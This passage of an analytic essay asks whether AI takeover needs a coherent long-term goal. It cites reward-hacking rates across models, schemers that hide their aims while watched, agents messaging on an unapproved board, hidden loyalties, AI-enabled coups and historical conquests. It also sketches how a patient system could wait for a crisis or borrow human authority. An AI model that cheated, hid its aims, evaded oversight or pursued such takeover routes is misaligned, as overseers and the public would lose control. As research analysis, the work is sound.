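| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact figures are uncertain (the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the differences are far too large to be due to chance, even between models from the same developer. A safety test of one model is therefore weak evidence about the others.

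Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a different set of hacking tasks and found an average cheating rate of 33.0%. Strict instructions with a list of forbidden actions reduced this to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more when told not to.

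These differences partly reflect training. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's view that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape cheating. Developers can therefore change the odds, which makes the comparison with random draws imperfect.

### Why cheating is weak evidence about power

An agent that cheats usually wants, at most, to succeed at its current task, and may not care what happens afterwards. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro playing noughts and crosses and chess against a computer. It reports that the models cheated less when they had a workable alternative, and more as that alternative became less attractive. This looks like a rough weighing of pros and cons within a single game. The same weighing could favour a takeover,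 but only in a system that valued something a takeover would provide.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since a schemer would avoid cheating where someone might catch it. The model with the most dangerous long-term aim could therefore have one of the lowest rates in the table.

Some people see a closer connection. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August showing that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. That is a good reason for developers to stop rewarding cheating, but it doesn't show that a model that cheats often has a lasting aim, or that the aim is power.

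### One system against all the others

The most goal-directed system may not be especially capable. If goal-directedness and capability are unrelated, the most goal-directed of 100 systems can be expected to have only average capability. If the correlation is 0.5, it can be expected to be about 1.25 standard deviations above average in capability, and the most capable system about 2.5.

The correlation is probably positive. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that systems with more powerful hidden reasoning are more likely to work against their developers without anyone noticing. People also give capable systems more access and check their work less. But Redwood Research stresses that a system that escaped a company's control would still have to out-compete humanity to take over, which would be difficult even if its developer had been completely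 reckless.

A single persistent system would also face other AI systems. Among 100 systems with normally distributed capabilities, the best is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the second best about 2.1, so the leader usually has close rivals. Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence. One reply was that the aligned systems would need a workable defence against every dangerous technology the misaligned one might develop. The objection is fair because an attacker can choose the weakest point. But an attacker that wants to rule also has to survive the response, which is harder than causing damage.

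Developers also select against misconduct they can see. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, and *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training was teaching its models. Such efforts make an openly power-hungry system less likely to survive, but they don't necessarily remove one that hides its aims. Redwood Research points out that companies prefer training methods whose models behave well in use, and a schemer would behave well for as long as people were watching. Christiano says in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment. Building many systems creates more chances for a bad one to appear and leaves fewer people to inspect each one.

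### When one system would be enough

A large lead would make the other systems much less useful as a defence. Such a lead is most plausible if progress is so fast that a company's newest internal system is far ahead of anything its rivals or the public can use. Christiano suggests that with a fast enough takeoff, the selection he describes would happen inside one AI lab instead of across the world. But even a large lead might not be enough if people still controlled the weapons, power supplies and computers that the system needed.

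A system with a smaller lead could still succeed if its opposition were weak. Christiano thinks an irrecoverable failure would most likely begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. By then, people would depend on automated systems that they couldn't quickly replace, and a few failures might set off others. A persistent system could behave well for years and then act when a crisis came, without having to cause the crisis itself. This would require patience but not a year-by-year plan.

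A single power-seeking model could be copied to supply a million workers, so "one system" can mean a large workforce. Its combined strength depends on the copies agreeing with one another, having enough computing power to run, and going unnoticed.

A system without enough copies of itself might find allies among other AIs, either by bargaining with them or by spreading its aim to them, as agents have spread cheating among their teammates. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work in isolation, but Faisal reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. But those agents all had the same aim, and a system trying to take over would have to win over others that had much less reason to help it.

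## People who supply the long-term goal

Some politicians and generals pursue power for decades, so a long-term goal need not come from AI training. A shortage of people willing to help often stops them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could provide that help, allowing a small group or even one person to seize a state.

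*Extreme power concentration*, a later essay from the research group EuroSafeAI, quotes Davidson's comparison of AI-enabled coups with AI takeover. In both, people develop superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't try to do what its developers or users want, and it keeps the power. In a coup, a small group controls the AI and receives the power. The group has the far-reaching goal, so evidence that AI systems have no such goals doesn't weaken the argument about coups.

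### Why plotters need other people

A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. According to *Extreme power concentration*, this is why political scientists model coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

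Suppose a country has 100 army units and a coup needs 60 of them. Each commander wants to be on the winning side, and faces execution for joining a coup that fails. Each therefore joins if he expects enough of the others to join, and otherwise stays loyal. So the plotter has to convince the commanders that the others will join, without getting caught.

Now suppose 40 of the units are drones that obey the plotter. Only 20 of the 60 human commanders have to join, and if they know whom the drones obey, joining looks much safer. If 60 of the units are drones, the plotter doesn't need any human commanders to join, although the human units might still fight. Automation can therefore weaken this check well before there are enough drones to remove it.

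*Extreme power concentration* adds that democracies prevent coups more through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision than by setting armed forces against one another. These protections depend on anyone seizing power needing many people to cooperate. A government that gets its revenue from automated industry also depends less on its citizens' labour, and the essay compares such governments to those of oil states, which usually have a poor political record.

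Hadshar also thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, she points out that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and may not hold against vast numbers of fast AI workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which treats takeover by humans and takeover by AI as separate dangers, uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to illustrate the problem of speed. At ten times the pace, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. A court that takes three weeks to hear a case would similarly struggle to check a leader whose AI staff can reorganise a ministry overnight.

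### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce loyal only to the leader of an institution. If a prime minister orders the tax office to investigate every opposition donor, human staff may object that they serve the public, but AI staff loyal only to the prime minister would start the investigations.

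Some of this loyalty might develop without anyone asking for it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes tests of eight leading models from different laboratories in simulated reporting relationships. The models' recommendations leaned towards their supervisor's personal interests, although nobody had told them to do this. The researchers attribute the bias to the chief executive's own incentives rather than to features of the company or project, such as how close the firm was to an earnings target. The result makes it harder to assume that an AI official will be neutral by default, although biased business advice is very different from helping with a coup.

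Another risk factor is a hidden loyalty. Someone who helps build a model could train it to serve them secretly while it appears to work for everyone. If armies and ministries then adopted the model, that person would have agents inside all of them. Like a schemer, such a model behaves well until the right moment, but its aim comes from a person.

Hidden loyalty requires much more coherence than open obedience. The model has to conceal the loyalty in every test, keep it across very different jobs, and recognise when to act. A secret loyalty might carry over between contexts as unreliably as the good behaviour that Kutasov and colleagues studied. The model could also reveal it in the wrong place, such as a customer's chat.

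The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. If a few people at one company or in one government can use far stronger systems than everyone else, they may gain a decisive advantage, and few outsiders will know what those systems can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore proposes keeping the best AI accessible to many parties and distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

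The essay *The coup that arrived early* argues that events have already made parts of the report's framing outdated, and that institutions meant to prevent these risks may be reproducing them.

### What the plotter needs from the AI

The purchasing agent with warehouses in Leeds and Lyon would need few changes to work for someone plotting a takeover. It could order 5,000 drones, rent storage for them and arrange the deliveries without knowing what they were for. It would have to be competent at those tasks, follow instructions, and make few enough mistakes that the plan still worked.

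| Property | If the AI seeks power for itself | If a person directs the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of its own | Must reach beyond the task | None needed |
| Planning horizon | Long enough for power to be worth having | As long as the assigned task |
| Persistence | Until the takeover is complete, unless scaffolding supplies it | Until the task is done |
| Agreement across copies | Copies share an aim or strike a bargain | Copies obey the same person |
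| Preference consistency | Enough to choose power when it is useful | Enough to follow instructions |

The person can also supply the judgement that recent models lack. A plotter with 20 years in politics could decide whom to trust and when to act, and leave the software, logistics and surveillance to the AI. Barak and Edelman recommended the same division of labour as a defence against AI with long-term goals, but someone planning a coup could use it equally well.

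### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Criminals and spies already use AI to pursue their own goals. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". Security teams originally used these frameworks, which are scaffolding for AI agents, to test their own defences. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient, but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

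The attackers need to specify very little. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, relays an example from Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, it had found and exploited a flaw in how a database handled commands. Loui says that many groups use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that they start a new session if one goes badly.

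An earlier espionage campaign, which Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, also depended on scaffolding. Its attackers used about as many techniques as groups that Anthropic rates as medium-risk, but unlike those groups, they had an AI agent coordinate the stages of the attack.

These cases show that people can get harmful, partly independent work from AI that has no harmful aim of its own. The cases are still very far from a coup. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agents are also noisy on a network, which helps defenders notice them, though future versions may be stealthier.

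AI's hacking ability is improving quickly. On 1 December, the NCSC followed up with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. But breaking into a state's computers would not make its soldiers obey the intruder, and the state's engineers could disconnect them.

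Criminals can also tolerate failures that would ruin a coup. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attacks. A gang that tries 200 companies can expect ten victims, and the 190 failures do it little harm. A coup might have ten steps, such as cutting communications and detaining ministers, that must all succeed on the same night. Even if each step has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60%. To reach 80%, each step needs to be about 98% reliable.

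### Refusals and informers

When a human supplies the goal, the strongest remaining part of the incoherence objection is that the AI may make errors at critical moments. Voting and checking can reduce these errors, but a plotter can't rehearse with the real parliament and army.

Another obstacle is that AI models don't obey consistently. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and a model that helps with a request once may refuse it when it is worded differently. For a plotter, though, an AI's refusal is much less dangerous than a soldier's. A soldier who refuses still knows about the plan and can warn others. If an AI copy refuses, the plotter can delete that session and try again, as hackers do. The plotter can also test the order on copies in a simulation beforehand, which would be reckless with human recruits.

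An AI that could alert someone would be a bigger threat to the plot. Suppose each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting a suspicious order to an outside authority. With 1,000 copies, the chance of at least one report is about 63%. With 10,000, a report is almost certain. Disagreement among copies protects the public in this case, because one dissenting copy may be enough. But copies with the same training may all stay silent, and a plotter who controls the computers could block their messages. A plotter could also split the work so finely that no copy sees anything suspicious.

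Refusals offer the least protection against people who control the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour that safety training produced. Developers, or a government that coerces them, can therefore retrain the model instead of having to trick it into helping, as a customer would.

### Would anyone attempt it?

Unreliable AI might deter a plotter who expects to lose everything if a coup fails. Suppose a minister values her present position at 30, ruling the country at 100 and failure at −100. An attempt with a probability p of success is worth 100p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds 30 only if p is above 65%, so the ten-step coup with a 60% chance of success isn't worth the risk for her.

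A president who expects to go to prison after leaving office might value leaving at −50, and would then attempt a coup if its chance of success were above 25%. So an AI's unreliability deters people with a comfortable alternative much more than desperate ones, and it deters only people who know about it. A plotter who believed an AI's false report that the preparations were complete might begin a coup that was bound to fail, and many people could still die in it.

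People would also still have to coordinate. Today's armies need human drivers, mechanics and infantry, and someone has to keep the data centres supplied with power. A plotter who depends on even a few dozen of these people still has to coordinate them, though there are fewer people to coordinate than before. This is a strong objection to the idea that present AI could replace a general's accomplices. The objection gets weaker as armies and ministries automate. *Extreme power concentration* treats robot armies as more speculative than large numbers of drones.

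Rivals will also have AI, and could use it to look for signs of a plot. How much this helps depends on whether their systems are nearly as good as the plotter's and whether they can use them freely. In cybersecurity, attackers currently have the advantage. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from the NCSC's David Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A coup differs because its opponents may include most of the army and the public. *Extreme power concentration* suggests giving AI systems different allegiances so that they check one another, which would also prevent a plotter from gaining control of every ministry at once by retraining a single model.

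A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and can't easily use people to control it. By the same reasoning, if AI systems seized a country and then handed it to the person who gave the orders, that would be evidence that they were well aligned with that person.

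### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the resulting problem for AI safety. An AI powerful enough to dominate humanity may take over if it doesn't do what people want, but if it does exactly what some people want, those people could take over. They argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, and perhaps often impossible, without some alignment, because the people attempting it couldn't rely on the AI to carry out a plan with many steps.

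They don't regard the dilemma as inescapable. In principle, developers could align an AI with the interests of everyone, which would leave no outsiders for it to harm on somebody's behalf. In practice, whoever controls the model can often use the same training methods to align it with someone else. Their argument implies that some changes reduce one risk while raising the other, and that others reduce both:

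| Change | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what its users want more faithfully | Falls | Rises |
| AI keeps up when those users change their minds | Falls | Rises |
| Highly advanced AI acts less on goals of its own | Falls | Rises |
| Companies and countries race less | Falls | Falls |
| Independent experts assess systems before release | Falls | Falls |

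The second row matters for long plans because an AI that shares its user's goals today, but won't follow when those goals change, may soon disagree with the user. The user then can't rely on it for the next step. This makes misuse harder, but it also means people can't redirect the AI.

Partial alignment could be the worst outcome, because an AI might obey well enough to build a biological weapon for one user but not well enough for anyone to keep it under control. The autumn attacks suggest that small-scale misuse needs only modest obedience, since older models with easily defeated safeguards were good enough. Seizing and holding a state would require far more obedience, so further progress in making AI obedient matters most for the largest kinds of misuse.

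The third row is harder to reconcile with the usual worry about goal-directed AI. An advanced system that consistently pursued the goal of resisting misuse might be very difficult for a plotter to use. But many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it and change its goals, and a plotter could exploit this too. *Extreme power concentration* recommends AI that follows the law rather than just its operator, and requiring several people to authorise important actions. To refuse a president's illegal order, such an AI would need a commitment that held up under pressure and across all its copies, which is a form of coherence. Developers would have to be confident that they had trained in the right commitment, because the AI might resist correction as firmly as it resisted the president.

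## What human seizures of power show about the planning required

Nobody who has seized power was an ideal agent. Conquerors and coup leaders misjudge their enemies, change their minds and quarrel with their friends, so their careers are some evidence of how much foresight and consistency seizing power requires.

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued in the 1950s that people can't choose as an ideal agent would, because they have limited time, information and ability to calculate. He called this bounded rationality. People look through a few options, rather than comparing every one, and take the first that is good enough. If nothing suitable turns up, they lower their standards.

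Taking the first good enough move often loses little value compared with searching for the best one. Suppose a commander considers moves one at a time, and each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. If he takes the first move worth at least 80, he will look at five moves and get a value of 90, on average. Choosing the best of 100 moves would get him about 99, but he would have to consider twenty times as many moves. To take the first good enough move, he needs a rough idea of what he wants and the ability to recognise a good next move, but not a plan that reaches to the end.

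### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In April 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He meant to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people, though he knew of it mainly from rumours. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this story and two others to argue that a fairly small AI could take over the world more easily than people usually assume.

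Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. Then a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, because his expedition was illegal. He marched to the coast, defeated it and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile the capital began to rebel, and he had to fight his way out with heavy losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, then returned in May 1521 and went on to defeat them with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors.

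Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor and governed through puppets while the Spaniards fought rebels and one another. Afonso de Albuquerque had more of a plan. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal devise a scheme to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the main ports, and by 1513 he had largely carried it out, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

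Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque all had steady ambitions and some steady methods, such as recruiting the local enemies of whoever was in charge. Kokotajlo suspects that experience mattered as much as weapons, since Pizarro could learn from Cortés and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for about a century. But Cortés can't have planned for a second Spanish army, losing the capital or smallpox, and the conquerors were far from united. Still, Kokotajlo credits them with long-term plans that worked, and Albuquerque's took seven years, so these cases aren't evidence that foresight was useless.

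The main dispute about the essay is over disease. Matthew Barnett replied that smallpox and other European diseases destroyed the American empires, and that Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity, until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He added that even if disease killed 90% of the Americans, a small force would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett thought this arithmetic missed the point, because a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command.

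Kokotajlo then pointed out that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured the emperor and found allies, and that the early death toll was probably closer to half. The Black Death was about as deadly in Europe, but small bands of adventurers did not take over governments there. He briefly limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading three history books. The timing supports him on how Cortés got started, but less on the final siege, when the epidemic had already weakened the defenders. Other readers thought he underrated horses and, in the Indian Ocean, better ships.

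Kokotajlo infers that a modest advantage in strategy and diplomacy might be enough for an AI to take over the world, and that the fighting might be between people with AI advisers and people without them. He admits that no AI would have experience of doing this, but suggests that greater intelligence might make up for it. That suggestion is the least certain part of the comparison, since the conquerors had practiced repeatedly and an AI would have to get much of the takeover right the first time.

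### Coups as contests over expectations

Coups provide many more cases, including failures. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, assembled a list that they still update. They count any open, illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove a country's leader, and they call it a success if the plotters hold power for seven days. The list has 491 attempts between 1950 and 2024. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 leaders removed by coups over the same period, so about half of the attempts succeeded. The figures may change, because Powell and Thyne announced substantial revisions in August 2026.

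A success rate of one half overstates how easy coups are, because it leaves out plots that were never attempted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate register covering 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that went no further. By that count, 54% of attempts succeeded but only 41% of known plots did, and many other plotters presumably gave up without anyone finding out.

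Plotters also choose when to act. According to *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026), the success rate of coups therefore reflects how much risk plotters accept, not how strong governments are. Suppose failure would be as bad for a group of officers as success would be good. They will wait until their chance of success reaches 50%, and about half of such attempts will succeed, even if the chance on an ordinary day is one in a thousand. Waiting like this takes patience and a fair sense of the odds, but not a detailed plan.

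The political scientist Naunihal Singh investigated what happens once a coup has begun in *Seizing Power* (2014). As Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains, earlier writers had treated coups either as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections, which the more popular side wins. Singh interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana, and most said that their own politics had little to do with which side they took. They joined whichever side looked likely to win, partly to protect their soldiers. (This is the same coordination problem that AI could ease for someone plotting a coup.)

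The plotters therefore have to persuade everyone that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", which *Power Lies Trembling* explains as creating self-fulfilling common knowledge. This is why plotters so often head for the radio station. In Moscow in 1991, the generals who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the generals in large numbers. The generals began to doubt that their troops would obey, and called off their attack on the parliament.

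On this account, a coup needs a great deal of coherence, but only for a very short time. The plotters' message has to be clear and consistent. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, gives the example of Hugo Chávez, whose attempt to overthrow the Venezuelan government had wide support but failed, in Singh's view, because the message was garbled. Plotters also benefit from an organisation that already exists. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that high-ranking officers are the largest group among coup leaders, and Singh finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often. What the plotters intend to do in five years hardly matters during the coup, and they may not agree about it.

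But messages work only within limits that people already accept. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. Orbach argues that this claim lost credibility once people learned Hitler had survived their bomb, because both sides believed soldiers wouldn't act against him while he lived. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion that seemed to be gaining support collapsed after the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh uses a 1967 attempt in Ghana to illustrate the power of messages, but according to The Strategy Bridge, it ended when loyal officers arrested the plotters.

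If an AI announced that it had taken charge, people would strongly expect nobody to obey a machine, so the AI would probably do better to have a general make the announcement.

### Hitler's aims and improvisations

In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that Adolf Hitler had no plan. According to Taylor, Hitler shared earlier German statesmen's aim of making Germany strong again and took the opportunities that other people's blunders gave him. Taylor concluded that war broke out in 1939 by mistake.

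Hugh Trevor-Roper attacked this view in an essay reprinted in *The Origins of the Second World War* (Robertson, 1971). He pointed out that Hitler had called for the conquest of land in Russia in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, repeated this for years, and invaded Russia in 1941. In November 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany must solve its need for space by force by 1943–45 at the latest, with Austria and Czechoslovakia as first targets. Trevor-Roper also noted that people who had read and believed *Mein Kampf* correctly predicted Hitler's course. Such evidence should count for goal-directedness in any system, because assuming the aim led to better predictions than ignoring it.

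A steady aim is compatible with a lot of improvisation. In the same collection, Alan Bullock describes how Hitler took over Austria in March 1938. Hitler had demanded union with Austria on the first page of *Mein Kampf*, but he had no plans for an invasion when the Austrian chancellor suddenly announced a referendum. His staff improvised a plan in a day, and by one general's estimate 70% of the tanks and lorries broke down on the road to Vienna. Hitler decided to annex the country, instead of making it a satellite, only after he had reached the Austrian city of Linz.

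Later historians divided along similar lines. *Was World War II the Result of Hitler's Master Plan?* presents both positions. Andreas Hillgruber argues that Hitler followed a programme in stages: first an empire in continental Europe, then colonies and an Atlantic navy, and finally, after his death, a struggle with the United States. Ian Kershaw reports the opposing case, including Martin Broszat's observation that before 1939 Hitler had no clear idea what to do about Poland. A master plan to invade Russia would be expected to cover Poland, which lay between Germany and Russia.

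In *The Crises of 1938*, written in 2008, Kershaw described a general though not universal agreement that Hitler had no plainly defined programme but was not merely an opportunist. In this view, Hitler had a few ideas that never changed, chiefly the "removal" of the Jews and expansion to the east, and he adapted nearly everything else to circumstances. In an interview with Rees in *Hitler's expansionist aims*, Kershaw said that foreign politicians had preferred to believe Hitler had outgrown the aims of *Mein Kampf*.

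Hitler's regime was much less coherent than he was. Kershaw (1993), in *Working towards the Führer*, describes many competing agencies with no forum for collective decisions. Officials acted on their guesses about what Hitler would want, and his vision, though vague, was enough to push them in the same direction. Times Higher Education's *A last word on the Führer and Third Reich* notes that this generally radicalised the Nazi programme faster than Hitler had intended, without changing its direction. Copies of an AI model might similarly work towards one result without a shared plan, but they would need to share a rough idea of what was wanted.

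Hitler's case also shows the damage poor planning can do. He expected to defeat Russia in four to five months, sent the army in without winter clothing, and ordered a cut in arms production just before the invasion. Kershaw judges that Germany had lost its gamble for world power by the end of 1941, and that the regime's disorder made it incapable of outlasting its leader. Improvisation had worked well while Hitler's opponents were divided and reluctant to fight, but it worked much worse against enemies who had recovered from their surprise.

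### The East India Company

The British conquest of India may have been even less planned. In 1883, the historian J. R. Seeley wrote that Britain seemed to have conquered and peopled half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". He considered India an especially clear case of accidental conquest.

The East India Company received its charter in 1600 to trade. In 1756, the ruler of Bengal captured its settlement at Calcutta, and Robert Clive sailed from Madras to recover it. After retaking it, he conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's own commanders. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler, and Clive received £234,000. In 1765, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company used this revenue to pay for a larger army, which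 protected the revenue and won more territory to tax.

The directors in London often opposed these wars because they were expensive, but their letters took months to reach India. In 1784, Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the nation's wishes. The Company kept conquering, and by the middle of the 19th century it controlled most of the subcontinent.

Seeley's phrase has several problems. He was partly scolding the English for paying so little attention to their empire, which is different from saying that nobody intended to build it. Clive knew he was overthrowing a government. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, deliberately expanded the Company's territory on a large scale, until the directors' anger over the cost contributed to his return to Britain. Talk of absent-mindedness can also excuse people who planned particular wars and grew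 rich from them.

No one planned the East India Company's conquest of India as a whole, though many people planned its next war or treaty. Its paid staff, disciplined army, careful accounts and constant need for revenue lasted while individual officials came and went. The Company resembles the patterns Christiano describes, which expand their influence without a detailed long-term plan. But each step depended on someone like Clive who could see what he stood to gain.

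### Failures, allies and short reigns

Famous conquerors are a poor sample, because most people who try to seize an empire and fail don't become famous. Suppose 900 people improvise, each with a 1% chance of success, and 100 plan carefully, each with a 5% chance. On average, nine improvisers and five planners will succeed. Someone who studied only the winners would see mostly improvisers and might conclude that planning hardly matters, even though it made success five times as likely.

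Kokotajlo replies to the charge that he cherry-picked his cases by arguing that three such conquests, from one small region within a few decades, can't be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors didn't have many failures. But some expeditions did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that came to arrest Cortés, later took about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto spent three years looking for another rich empire in North America and died by the Mississippi without conquering one. Survivors' accounts also need to be read with caution. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war, and Cortés, whose expedition was illegal, had strong reason to make his decisions look wise and deliberate.

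The winners also had a great deal of human help, and several soon lost what they had won.

| Who | What they took | Whose help they needed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | The Aztec empire | Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs | The Spanish Crown soon gave the government to others |
| Pizarro | The Inca empire | Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Rival Spaniards killed him in 1541 |
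| Albuquerque | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Local rulers and soldiers | Rivals at court had him replaced |
| Hitler | Most of continental Europe | Voters, officials, industry and the army | Defeat and suicide 12 years after taking office |
| East India Company | Most of India | Indian soldiers, bankers and princes | The British government took over in 1858 |

Much of this help depended on a claim to authority that other people recognised. Cortés presented himself as the envoy of a great king, the Company collected taxes in the emperor's name, and Hitler became chancellor by legal appointment. According to The New York Review of Books, Kershaw stresses in his biography how much chance and other people's manipulations helped bring Hitler to power. An AI would have no such claim of its own. It might borrow authority by working through a president or a company, as Kokotajlo suggests, but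 they would have to keep cooperating until it no longer needed them.

None of these victors took over the whole world, and taking one country leaves outsiders who can interfere. ADF Magazine reported that forces from neighbouring countries and the Nigerian air force helped defeat a coup attempt by soldiers in Benin in late 2025. A global AI takeover would have to overcome all such outsiders, which makes it harder than anything in the table, but if it succeeded, no outsiders would be left to reverse it.

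Cortés and hundreds of coup leaders seized power without being ideal planners. Even a small and biased sample like this can refute the claim that seizing power requires an ideal planner, because one clear exception is enough. But we can't use it to estimate an AI's odds, because an AI would have different strengths and would face people who know these stories.

These cases also can't show that an inconsistent AI would want power. The people in them were inconsistent in many ways, but they wanted land, money or glory before they started, and they still wanted it after a setback. Cortés, for example, lost the Aztec capital in 1520 and spent the next year preparing to take it back. A model whose aims change with its instructions might be just as good at finding the next step toward power but have no reason to take it.

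## Whether better strategy than human institutions is enough

An AI that wanted power would face governments, companies and armies rather than an ideal agent. These institutions also forget what they decided, work against themselves and change course after an election. If the AI only has to be better than they are at getting its way, it doesn't have to be coherent either.

One participant in the online debate over the hot mess paper argued that an agent can permanently disempower a more coherent but less intelligent one if the gap in intelligence is wide enough. The more intelligent agent could work on becoming more coherent, but it may gain more by pursuing what it wants without doing so. The exception is an AI with nearly unlimited goals, which has more reason to invest in coherence first. The commenter also suggested, without claiming any evidence, that a small gain in intelligence may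 often make up for a large loss of coherence.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a simpler version of the point in Toronto. Field quotes him as saying that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling more intelligent ones. But more intelligent species rarely control all the others either. Grace observes that elephants don't rule gnats, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Power also comes from money, allies, legal rights and other people's trust, and an AI may start with very little of these.

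### A contest between two messy sides

A simple model from economics shows how intelligence and coherence might trade off. As in Sohl-Dickstein's comparison of humans and sea anemones, let each side's strength be its capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently, here called its coordination. If the AI's strength is a and the institutions' strength is b, the AI wins with probability

a^m / (a^m + b^m)

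The exponent m sets how reliably the stronger side wins. At m = 0 both sides are equally likely to win, and at high values the stronger side almost always wins.

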